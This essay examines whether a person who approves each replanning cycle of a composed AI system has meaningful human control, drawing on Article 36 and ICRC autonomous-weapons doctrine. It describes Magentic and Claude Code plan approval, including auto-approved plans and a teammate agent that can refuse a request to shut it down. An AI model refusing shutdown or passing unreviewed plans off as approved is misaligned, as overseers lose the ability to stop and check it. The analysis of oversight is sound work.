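# Meaningful human control and the approval of AI plans: what the autonomous weapons doctrine says about a person who signs off each replanning cycle

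## What does a person approve when an AI system replans?

Meaningful human control is a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase into that debate. The standard requires a person to have enough control over a machine's action to exercise judgement and bear responsibility for it. Merely being present, or pressing a button on cue, does not meet it.

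A similar problem has arisen in ordinary office and coding software, where AI systems now draw up plans, carry them out, check the results and write new plans when something goes wrong. Some of these systems use *plan approval*, meaning that they carry out no new plan until a person, the *approver*, accepts it. It is hard to determine how much the approver controls, because much of what the system does is not in the plan the approver reads.

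### The system behind the plan

A *composed AI system* consists of separate AI services, and its overall behaviour comes from how they connect. One service may forecast demand while another writes code or sends messages. The *orchestrator* divides a goal into steps, assigns the steps to services and combines the results. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026), it also manages the memory that the services share and turns plain-language decisions into concrete operations, such as a change to a database. This translation matters to anyone who approves plans, because a person can accept "Warn the clinics about the delay" when the system has yet to settle which clinics to warn, in what words and when.

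In an invented example, an orchestrator uses four services to keep 60 clinics supplied, 20 of them rural. A forecasting service estimates what each clinic will use, a purchasing service places orders, a routing service assigns deliveries to vans, and a messaging service writes to clinics and drivers. Each plan has about 40 actions, such as one order, one delivery stop or one message. Delays force the orchestrator to replan six times a day, five days a week, and a human coordinator approves every new plan before any of it goes ahead.

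### One replanning cycle

A *replanning cycle* is one round of planning, acting, monitoring and revising the plan. It starts from a goal that a person has set. In the clinic example, the goal is to keep the clinics supplied, and it stays the same all week while the plans change. The orchestrator turns the goal into a plan of about 40 actions and matches each action to a service. Once the coordinator accepts the plan, the services carry it out by sending orders to wholesalers, dispatching vans and messaging clinics.

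Meanwhile the orchestrator compares reports from the services with what the plan predicted. It continues until there is a trigger, which is an event or measurement that makes it abandon the current plan. For example, a wholesaler might ship late, so that two vans would leave half empty. The orchestrator then gets new estimates from the forecasting service, moves some stops, adds or cancels orders, drafts new messages and sends the revised plan to the coordinator. The afternoon's plan has to work around any order that already went out under the morning's plan, whether or not the coordinator would choose it again.

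Commercial tools follow much the same outline. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, includes a pattern called Magentic, in which a "manager" agent directs a team of specialist agents. (An agent here is an AI model that can take actions, for example by running code.) The manager writes a plan, then works in rounds, each time selecting a specialist and sending it an instruction. It also keeps a *progress ledger*, which records whether the team has satisfied the request, whether it is repeating the same steps, whether it is making progress, which agent acts next, and what that agent should do.

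Each consecutive round without progress adds to a stall counter. When the count exceeds a limit the developer sets, the manager resets and replans automatically. In Microsoft's basic example, the limits are three stalls, two resets and ten rounds. Developers have good reason to set such limits, since Paduraru and colleagues list repeated replanning without execution among the ways these systems fail.

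The stall counter detects when a team has stopped making progress. If the team moves steadily toward a poor result, the counter stays at zero, so the manager writes no new plan and the approver hears nothing. Similarly, the clinic system replans only when there is a delay, so vans that arrive on time with the wrong stock don't trigger a new plan.

### What the approver sees and can do

Plan review in Magentic is optional. Microsoft turns it off by default in Python and on by default in .NET, so a Python developer who never changes the setting builds a system that replans without anyone approving the new plan.

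When review is on, the manager pauses and the approver receives a request containing the proposed plan, the current progress ledger (empty for the first plan), and a flag that shows whether a stall caused the replan. The approver can approve the plan as it stands or send written feedback, which makes the manager plan again. In Microsoft's sample code, approving takes less effort than asking for a revision, because pressing Enter on an empty line counts as approval while a revision has to be typed, though developers can build something better. The request doesn't include the previous plan, so an approver who wants to know what has changed since the last request has to rely on memory or on whatever else the developer puts on the screen.

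The approved plan leaves a lot open. The developer picks the agents and sets the limits, but as the engineer Evan Mattson wrote in Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." The manager still chooses the next agent and instruction each round, and it may call agents repeatedly and in any order.

Paduraru and colleagues give a formal version of this looseness. They write one run of a system as a trace,

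τ = (s₀, a₀, o₁, s₁, …, s_T),

where each *s* is the state of the system and its surroundings, each *a* is an action, and each *o* is what comes back, such as a database entry or an error message. The acting agent's next action is a random draw whose probabilities depend on the agent's current context and on the shared memory. The next state is a random draw too, because outside services and conditions vary. One approved plan can therefore lead to many different traces. In a system like Magentic, the approver accepts a description of intended work and does not choose among the runs that could follow from it. A plan that fixed every order and every delivery stop would narrow the range considerably, though it would also break more often and need more replans.

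Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, gives the approver more choices. In plan mode, the agent explores a project and proposes changes, but it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can then let the agent proceed in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. The user can also approve the plan but check each edit by hand, reject it and ask for changes, or rewrite it in a text editor. Approval ends plan mode until the user switches it back on, so the agent can change course during the work without submitting a new plan. Anthropic warns against treating auto mode as a replacement for review of sensitive operations.

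An AI system's plan can be marked as approved without anyone reviewing it. Claude Code has an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead agent coordinates several teammates. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a teammate that has to plan before starting work sends the lead a plan approval request, which the software approves on arrival without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through permission checks, but a log of approved plans from such a team would not be evidence that any human or AI had read them.

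The same feature shows that the power to stop a system also varies in strength. A user can select a teammate and stop it with one key, but if the user asks the lead to shut it down, the teammate can refuse and give a reason.

### Why approval might fall short of control

The idea of building advanced AI out of parts, with people choosing what the parts do, is older than these products. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed it as an alternative to the then common picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's account, general capability can come from many bounded services, each built for a particular task, and some of those services coordinate others. People need not hand over large decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

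Drexler applied that argument to strategy, where quality matters more than speed and people have time to deliberate. He expected competition to favour direct AI control for fast "tactical" work such as missile guidance or financial trading. Supplying clinics six times a day falls between the two. The products also seem to depart from Drexler's picture. He imagined advisers that lay out several options with different costs, benefits and risks, whereas an approver in Magentic receives one plan and can accept it or send it back.

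Drexler did not claim that the design was safe by construction. Interacting services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour as a group, and Drexler called for further study of how to avoid it. Drexler also did not think effective human oversight would be enough, since a system can give people what they think they want and still harm them.

Later works develop the worry about groups. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills, which can form a group agent much as people form a corporation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that such a group may have representations and motivations distinct from those of its members. If so, a person could check every component, find nothing wrong, and still miss what the group is doing. Both works argue from theories of group agency, and their conjecture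 concerns more advanced systems, so there is little basis for applying it directly to four services that deliver bandages.

A plainer reason for doubt already applies to the clinics and does not depend on a group mind emerging. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions accumulate over time, so a good final result does not show that the system behaved acceptably along the way. Suppose that each of 30 plans in a week postpones one rural delivery, each time for a sensible reason. The coordinator approves 30 reasonable plans but is never asked to approve the *trajectory*, which is the whole sequence of actions that the system takes over those plans.

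If a rural clinic then runs out of a medicine and a patient suffers, someone will ask who is responsible. A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Approval puts the coordinator's name on every plan, but that may not be enough to close the gap. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a person "in the loop" may be able to influence one part of a process while other parts matter more morally, or may lack the information and options to influence it at all. The person may also be unable to appreciate what the system can really do.

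Some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair to them and hard to enforce in court. A signature could therefore make it look as though someone is responsible for a plan when the responsibility gap remains.

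The clinic coordinator is better placed than many approvers, assuming they can accept a plan, reject it with a comment, edit any line or stop the system altogether. But they have only three minutes for each plan of 40 actions, or 4.5 seconds per action. Over a week, that makes 30 plans, 1,200 lines and 90 minutes of reading. Many lines will repeat from one plan to the next, and nobody would spread attention evenly. But a coordinator who gives two minutes to one doubtful order has about a second and a half for each of the other 39 actions. Evidence can show how well people judge under such conditions, but we also need to establish what meaningful human control requires of them and which of its conditions the coordinator's approval meets.

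## What did Article 36 mean by "meaningful human control"?

Article 36 is a small British campaign group that works to reduce the harm weapons do. It takes its name from a clause in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The clause obliges states to check whether new weapons would be legal to use. Other organisations had already called for "human control" over weapons, but Article 36 coined the longer phrase, according to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). (UNIDIR is the United Nations' research institute on disarmament.)

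Article 36 introduced the phrase in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. A defence minister had promised that weapons would always operate under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry said that letting the drone fire using its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and thought this would be legal if the control system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that a person always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control means little until the government explains what kind of control it means.

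The group set three requirements for each attack. The operator and planners need information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for each suggested target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

### When pressing the button is not control

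In April 2016, governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In a background paper for the meeting, *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Article 36 based its case on two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control.
2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

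The premises imply that some human control is necessary and that it must be more than nominal. Article 36 calls the required level of control "meaningful", but the premises don't establish what that level is.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates the second premise with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what the weapon is hitting or why. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see may have only seconds to decide, and knows about the target only through sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still think the pilot is in control, because the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. If that's right, we can't tell whether someone has control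 just from how many seconds they had or whether a machine supplied the facts.

### Why each attack needs its own judgement

The first premise appeals to common opinion, which not everyone will share. Article 36 also argues from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which places duties on people. In Article 36's view, a weapon programmed to strike heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the law, even if all its strikes are lawful. A human commander has to anticipate the results of that process when assessing whether the attack is legal.

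Under Additional Protocol I, those people must direct an attack at a specific military objective whose destruction or capture offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. They must verify the objective, choose suitable means, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the advantage, and cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. A commander can't do all this just once, because circumstances change. For example, a bridge may offer a military advantage on Monday, when an armoured column is about to cross it, but none by Friday.

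Article 36 concludes that a machine may not identify and attack an objective unless a person has made a legal judgement about attacking that objective at that time. The person also needs a way to put that judgement into effect. So a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, and it may not set its own military objectives.

On this argument, a person would still have the duty to judge even if a weapon were better than any soldier at telling tanks from tractors. In 2013 Article 36 gave a further reason for keeping the duty with people. The law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but no formula determines when harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement. Article 36 added that the rules get their authority from people who could break them and repeatedly choose not to. It doubted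 that anyone would want to deploy machines that were free to make that choice.

A critic could accept that the law addresses only humans and still dispute the conclusion. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has made a judgement, and the critic might say that this judgement covers everything the weapon goes on to do. Horowitz and Scharre describe a school of thought on which the legal rules are the same whether a person strikes a target directly or deploys a weapon that selects its own targets. On that view, meaningful human control is a principle for designing and using weapons that helps people comply with existing law. Others treat it as an additional requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal.

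Article 36 thinks existing law implies that a human must judge each attack, but it wants a treaty to make this requirement explicit. Its main worry is that the word "attack" can be interpreted too broadly.

### How one attack could come to cover too much

Article 36 accepts that an attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and that the law doesn't limit its size in metres or minutes. But in remarks to an earlier UN meeting, Article 36 (2015) insisted that an attack must have boundaries in time and space. Without them, a commander could call a whole campaign one attack and satisfy the demand for a judgement per attack by making just one.

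Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles in one valley over the next 20 minutes, after checking that no civilians are there. Then suppose the commander sends the same weapon to destroy armoured vehicles anywhere in a province over the next month. In both cases the commander makes one decision and presses one button. But in the second case the commander can't know which vehicles the weapon will hit, who will be standing next to them, or whether hitting them will still serve any purpose.

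Armed forces distinguish the tactical level of war, where local engagements take place, from the broader operational and strategic levels. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will move legal judgement from the tactical level to the higher ones. People judging only at the strategic level might approve a large operation because of its expected overall results, even though it contained many actions that would be illegal taken separately. People can estimate the risks to civilians more accurately when they assess specific events over a shorter period and a smaller area.

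Weapons reviews might miss a gradual change in what counts as an attack. A reviewer tests a new weapon against the law, but if using such weapons causes that change, it also alters the legal standard the reviewer applies. Article 36 therefore rejects the idea that national reviews are a sufficient answer to autonomous weapons.

Article 36 admits that neither existing law nor its own account of control identifies exactly where an attack should end. In its example, a weapon strikes several vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. This might be reasonable if the vehicles are in a fairly small area that the commander knows about. As they spread out, the commander understands less about their surroundings, until at some point a legal assessment no longer makes sense.

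Time limits raise a similar problem. UNIDIR asked whether users would set a weapon to reactivate automatically each time its limit ran out. Putting a person in charge of each renewal would help only if that person looked again at the circumstances.

### Four elements of control

Article 36's 2016 paper divides control into four "key elements".

The first is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. People can expect a predictable weapon to respond in certain ways. A reliable weapon seldom fails, and its designers have made sure that when it does, it doesn't cause the outcomes they most want to avoid. The people who use a transparent weapon can understand how it works.

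Users also need accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the context. The outcome includes any side effects the commander wants to avoid. Understanding the technology includes knowing the weapon's *target profile*, the pattern of sensor data that it treats as the sign of a target. A profile meant for military vehicles might also match some civilian ones, so the commander has to know what else fits it. Different people and machines may gather this information, but at some point it has to be combined so that someone can make an informed judgement.

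The third element is timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene. Information goes out of date, so a person should activate a weapon while what they know is still true. If the weapon then runs for a long time, someone may need to be able to stop it, and to know when they should. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) suggests that weapons reviewers ask whether the weapon reports enough for a commander to judge if it should continue, and whether the commander can switch it off or change its instructions.

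Finally, accountability must cover both the commander responsible for the attack and the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

These elements help explain why a larger area and a longer duration mean less control. Whether a weapon is predictable depends partly on its surroundings. Of two equally complex environments, the larger one contains more that the commander doesn't know about. The sea is simpler than the land, though, so a commander might understand a large stretch of sea better than a small town. With more time, people and vehicles can enter or leave in ways that nobody foresaw. The commander's intentions may also change after the weapon has started. In 2015 Article 36 added that control is also reduced by broad target profiles and by surroundings with many people and objects that match them.

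One factor can partly make up for another. For example, a weapon with a broad target profile might have to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter running time than a weapon with a narrow one. This makes it hard to reduce the standard to a single number, such as a maximum running time.

The elements apply to a whole system, whose parts may be far apart. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) gave the example of an armed drone. The drone isn't an autonomous weapon when a human operator directs it to a specific target. If a separate computer and sensor system directs it to a target instead, the drone becomes part of an autonomous weapon. In 2017 the group argued that states should review the entire system again whenever someone connects its components in a new way, and that a software change could fundamentally change human control. The same applies to AI systems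 composed of several parts.

### Before, during and after use

Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of autonomous weapons, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 extended the account in a second paper for the 2016 meeting, *Meaningful human control, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons*. They describe three layers of control, which operate before, during and after the use of force.

The first layer covers design, development, purchase and training. A commander can't predict what a weapon will do if its makers built it to be unpredictable, or never explained where it would work properly. Roff and Moyes want users to be able to query a system about its goals, subgoals and reasoning. If the user's goal changes, the system should adopt the new goal, and the user should be able to see that it has.

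During an attack, a commander weighs what they expect from the weapon in that place against the risk of unwanted results. Roff and Moyes think commanders have to make this judgment at the tactical level. A general's orders for the whole operation aren't enough, because the general didn't judge the individual attacks.

Roff and Moyes are more flexible about intervention. They say "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system or process to step in when people are too slow. This makes the element workable for very fast weapons. But an automatic cut-off involves no human judgement when it operates, so someone has to exercise that judgement earlier, when deciding what should trigger it.

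The third layer is accountability after the event. It also affects the other two layers, because people who expect to answer for their actions have a reason to take care. Roff and Moyes would treat autonomous weapons as tools and hold the people who use them responsible. They point out that the law already links responsibility to control. A commander who fails to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime is responsible only if the commander had effective control over that subordinate.

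It's less clear who is responsible when a weapon malfunctions. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air defence system, which mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots. They worry that similar cases in future could leave a responsibility gap, because the human controller didn't choose the targets the weapon struck. Roff and Moyes accept that existing law may need refining, perhaps by adapting ideas such as strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

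### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Critics have long complained that nobody knows what "meaningful" means. According to *Command Responsibility* (2021), an ambiguous term can help diplomats reach agreement but has little value as a legal obligation. States could sign the same treaty and expect different things from it. The United States might read the phrase as requiring weapons to carry out their commanders' intentions, while more cautious states might read it as requiring people to directly control every possible action of the weapon.

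Article 36 says that criticizing "meaningful" as vague misses the point, because it chose the word to show that states still had to define the kind of control they required. "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until they did. The group prefers "meaningful" partly because it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical, but it doesn't think the choice of adjective should hold up the talks. UNIDIR also noted that humanitarian law already contains important terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering".

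This is a good defence of the phrase as a topic for negotiation. It is less useful to a commander who needs to know whether a particular attack is allowed. The four elements are more specific, but each leaves open how much is enough.

Horowitz and Scharre looked for an answer in how armed forces already use weapons. They too worried about vagueness, and warned that an undefined phrase could become a platitude that only seemed to solve the problem. But they objected to definitions that were too strict. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can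 call back a thrown stone. We can't identify what is new about autonomy by using a standard that hardly any weapon has ever met.

They proposed three conditions instead:

1. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

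No one person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the lawyers, staff and commanders who selected it, and each of them is accountable for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre add that relying on other people doesn't mean trusting them blindly.

All this is fairly close to Article 36's view, and they explicitly preferred the group's demand for "adequate" information to a demand for full awareness. But they asked whether people should exercise meaningful control over each attack, the rules of engagement, or the design of the weapon, and did not choose. Article 36 is firmest on this question.

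The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version of its policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise those levels of judgment. The policy dates from November 2012, five months before Article 36's first paper. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States told a UN meeting that the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out commanders' and operators' intentions. It has consistently opposed any fixed threshold of human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

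The difference is one of substance. "Appropriate" lets the amount of judgement vary with the situation, which is sensible, since defending a ship from missiles is different from fighting in a city, but the formula sets no minimum. It also concerns what a weapon's design *allows* people to do, whereas Article 36 wants them to exercise control in practice. In 2017 Article 36 explained that it speaks of control as well as judgement because control is how a person's judgement affects what the machine does. Someone could judge an attack well and still have no way to act on their conclusion.

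The American formula also "has lacked a clear definition", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate panel's rules would make it more specific by requiring human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. These requirements overlap a good deal with Article 36's elements. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would also forbid the military from planning attacks with AI unless it incorporated appropriate levels of human judgement. But the bill doesn't describe what that judgement would look like, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

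### Article 36's position since 2024

In its May 2024 submission, Article 36 turned its account of control into proposals for a short treaty. Users would have to understand a weapon sufficiently, including what would make it apply force, and evaluate the context in which they planned to use it. They would also have to limit how long and over what area it operated, so that they could meaningfully apply existing legal rules. The treaty would prohibit any weapon that people could not use in this way.

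These duties would still permit some weapons that fire without a separate human decision for each target. Many countries have defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or mortar shells. Article 36 thinks people can keep meaningful control over these defences because they know what will trigger them and can decide where and for how long to run them.

Article 36 also wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. It thinks that letting a machine harm people based on sensor data is dehumanising, and that human commanders should determine who is a combatant. The ban goes beyond the four elements, since it would apply even with better information or a shorter running time.

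Later that year the group commented on a draft text for the UN talks that counted a weapon as autonomous even if it needed "nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) supported the clause because, without it, a manufacturer might add a button for someone to press before each strike and claim the weapon was no longer autonomous. The clause states the second premise from 2016 in something like legal form.

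The group also welcomed limits on the number of engagements and a rule that a weapon must not change its own mission parameters without appropriate human control and judgement. It accepted that off switches and self-destruct mechanisms could help, but warned states not to treat them as a solution in themselves. Training and testing should give users a "functional understanding" of the weapon in the actual circumstances of its use. Article 36 added that it is fair to hold users accountable for a weapon's effects only if they have meaningful human control.

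Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Article 36 helped to found, repeated the point about responsibility at the UN talks in March 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also called users' functional understanding a key component of meaningful human control. ThePrint reported that the draft text by then used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". Article 36 still uses its original wording, and its *Autonomous Weapons* page calls for a treaty that bans unacceptable autonomous weapons and ensures meaningful human control over the rest.

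## What does the Red Cross ask for, and what have states accepted?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helps victims of armed conflict and promotes humanitarian law. Like Article 36, it thinks a person must judge whether each attack is lawful. Article 36 lists what a person needs to have control, but the ICRC relies mainly on restricting what the machine may do.

### From the user's intentions to limits on the weapon

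In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the ICRC asked for a close connection between what a weapon's user intends and the eventual result of a particular attack. If a commander sends a weapon after tanks and it hits a tractor three hours later, the commander started the attack but hardly intended the result.

In its technical report *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019), the ICRC said that a person supervising a machine while it runs needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. If one is missing, the others may be useless. For example, an operator may see an air defence system turn towards an airliner and have a stop button within reach, but be unable to press it in time if the missile launches in half a second.

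The ICRC then worked with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). The two organisations described three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters, such as what it may strike, for how long and over what area.
- Controls on the environment, such as barriers that keep civilians out.
- Controls through human-machine interaction, such as supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

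In May 2021 the ICRC used these ideas to propose rules for a treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would limit all others by type of target, by duration, area and scale of use, by situation (only where no civilians or civilian objects are present), and by requiring human supervision and timely intervention.

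### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC makes its fullest legal argument for these proposals in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025 that it reissued in December with an executive summary. The paper covers any weapon that selects and strikes its own targets once activated, even without AI, so the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary examples.

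People who use an autonomous weapon don't choose the particular object it will hit. They probably won't know exactly when or where it will strike, or who will be nearby. Whether a strike is lawful depends on these facts. The law requires a judgement about each strike, which the ICRC calls a *context-specific* assessment, and the ICRC says only humans can be responsible for it. Machines may carry out technical tasks that contribute to the assessment, but a person must also judge whether the machines' work is good enough to rely on.

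A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know the target, time or place of each strike. The ICRC says the user must therefore assess all the possible strikes when activating the weapon. Each strike must be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The user must also allow for changes that they could reasonably foresee.

A weapon might circle over a stretch of coast for an hour and strike any military radar that switches on. Before activating it, the commander must consider every radar that might be there, every place it might be and every minute of the hour. If one radar could be on the roof of an occupied block of flats, where a strike would do excessive harm, the commander must not activate the weapon on those terms, even if all the others are on empty hillsides.

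Lawyers disagree about whether everything a weapon does after activation is one attack or several. In the ICRC's view, the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a target, but all of these attacks begin at activation, because that is the last step that requires a person.

This reading addresses Article 36's fear that commanders might call a whole campaign a single attack. A commander who activates a weapon for a month has launched every attack it makes in that month, and each must be lawful. But the ICRC is more flexible than Article 36 about when people exercise judgement, because it allows one decision to cover many strikes if the person was really able to assess them all.

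Some states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, say that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes. If several weapons target the radars of one air defence system, the commander can count each strike's contribution to disabling the system. But the whole attack must still be a finite event with defined limits, and a commander has to justify unrelated strikes one by one.

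The number of possible strikes grows quickly with the area, the running time and the variety of things that fit the target profile. The ICRC thinks people can assess them all only if strict limits keep the number down. On this view, the limits are not a substitute for human judgement.

### Why people and trucks make bad targets

An assessment made at activation is useful only if it's still true when the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore separates objects that are military by *nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from those that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. A tank is fairly likely to remain a lawful target for the next hour, but a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while it's carrying soldiers to the front.

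The second kind is also harder for sensors to identify. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon triggered by the signature of a particular military submarine, but a weapon designed to strike soldiers' utility trucks could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature.

People's legal status can change within seconds. It is illegal to attack soldiers who are surrendering or defenceless because of wounds, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium see a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States see it as a request to negotiate. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to raise it. Legal status can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected,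 but one who does so to help the enemy can be a lawful target during the theft.

Soldiers also misread such situations, and the ICRC acknowledges that these decisions are already complex for people. But a soldier can look at the person they are about to shoot, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon makes the assessment before knowing who that person will be. Better sensors would reduce mistakes without removing this difference. If machines became much better than soldiers at recognising surrender, the legal case for banning autonomous weapons that target people would be weaker, and the ICRC would have to rely more on its ethical objection to them.

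The other proposed ban is on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC compares using them to firing blind. It is especially worried about weapons that keep learning after activation and swarms whose group behaviour people can predict only probabilistically. Like Article 36, the ICRC thinks predictability depends on the surroundings, so users have to know whether darkness, bad weather or enemy deception could affect a weapon's sensors. Someone who activates a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon would be acceptable elsewhere.

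### Supervising a weapon and cancelling an attack

Commanders still have duties after judging an attack in advance. Humanitarian law also requires people to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC infers that instructions given beforehand are never enough on their own. People must keep their information up to date until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

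An autonomous weapon should be designed so that its user can monitor the situation, intervene and switch it off in time. If that's impossible, it needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. But having such a mechanism doesn't by itself mean the user has taken all feasible precautions.

The ICRC also rejects a weapon's speed as an excuse for a lack of supervision. Some weapons select and strike targets too fast for anyone to intervene, but somebody chose to use them. If another weapon was feasible and would have reduced the harm to civilians by giving a person the chance to intervene, the law may require the commander to use it instead. This principle is demanding because it treats the time available for human judgement as something people decide when they choose a weapon.

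Still, supervision is the most heavily qualified of the ICRC's proposed limits. Under its proposal, users must be able to supervise and intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", but the ICRC doesn't attach that phrase to the limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use. This fits how armed forces already use most autonomous weapons. Human operators supervise almost all of them in real time, but most also operate only where there are no civilians, and many are fixed in place. If the supervisor misses something, the other limits still reduce the harm.

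### Control by limiting what people delegate

Of the four kinds of limit, only the one on supervision and intervention depends mainly on what a person does while the weapon is running. The others restrict what people hand over to the machine. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems* to the UN Secretary-General in March 2024, the ICRC expected specific prohibitions and limits to secure human control, and did not require a treaty to include the words "human control" as an explicit rule.

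Asking for limits avoids much of the argument about the word "meaningful". It's also easier to check whether a weapon shut down after 30 minutes than whether its operator was thinking. But the ICRC doesn't specify a maximum number of minutes, square kilometres or strikes, so users and reviewers still have to decide how much is too much. And a commander could obey every limit while giving the attack little thought. The limits make a proper assessment possible, but it is existing humanitarian law that requires one.

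The ICRC points out that states have limited weapons in this way before. In 1907 they agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them. Landmine treaties in 1980 and 1996 added rules such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines could stay active. Most states eventually decided that these rules weren't enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, while mines aimed at vehicles remained legal. The ICRC similarly proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting those that target objects.

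### Systems that advise a person

The position paper leaves out *decision-support systems*, computer tools that help people make military decisions. Such a tool might combine drone footage with satellite images and suggest a building to strike. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), on military uses of AI, also lists these tools separately from autonomous weapons.

The separation follows from the ICRC's definition. A person who uses a computer's advice to choose a target can know what they are attacking, when and where. They don't have to assess many unknown strikes in advance, so limits designed to reduce the number of possible strikes would be irrelevant.

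A person who chooses a target on a computer's advice might still exercise little judgement. In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the military domain, the ICRC asked that systems giving such advice support human decisions, not replace them. This means people must still make the legal determinations, and need enough time and information to question the computer's output. The ICRC also says that, under the rules on precautions, people who decide on attacks must rely on information from all sources reasonably available to them, so a commander with other sources can't simply accept the computer's suggestion.

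This separation leaves a gap. Suppose a system proposes a hundred targets in a day and an officer accepts each one within seconds. If the officer's approval counts as human intervention, the ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons don't apply. Only general humanitarian law and the ICRC's advice on decision support apply, and the officer is in much the same position as Article 36's button-presser.

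### What states wrote in the UN working text

States have discussed these questions mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible "instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts, called the "rolling text".

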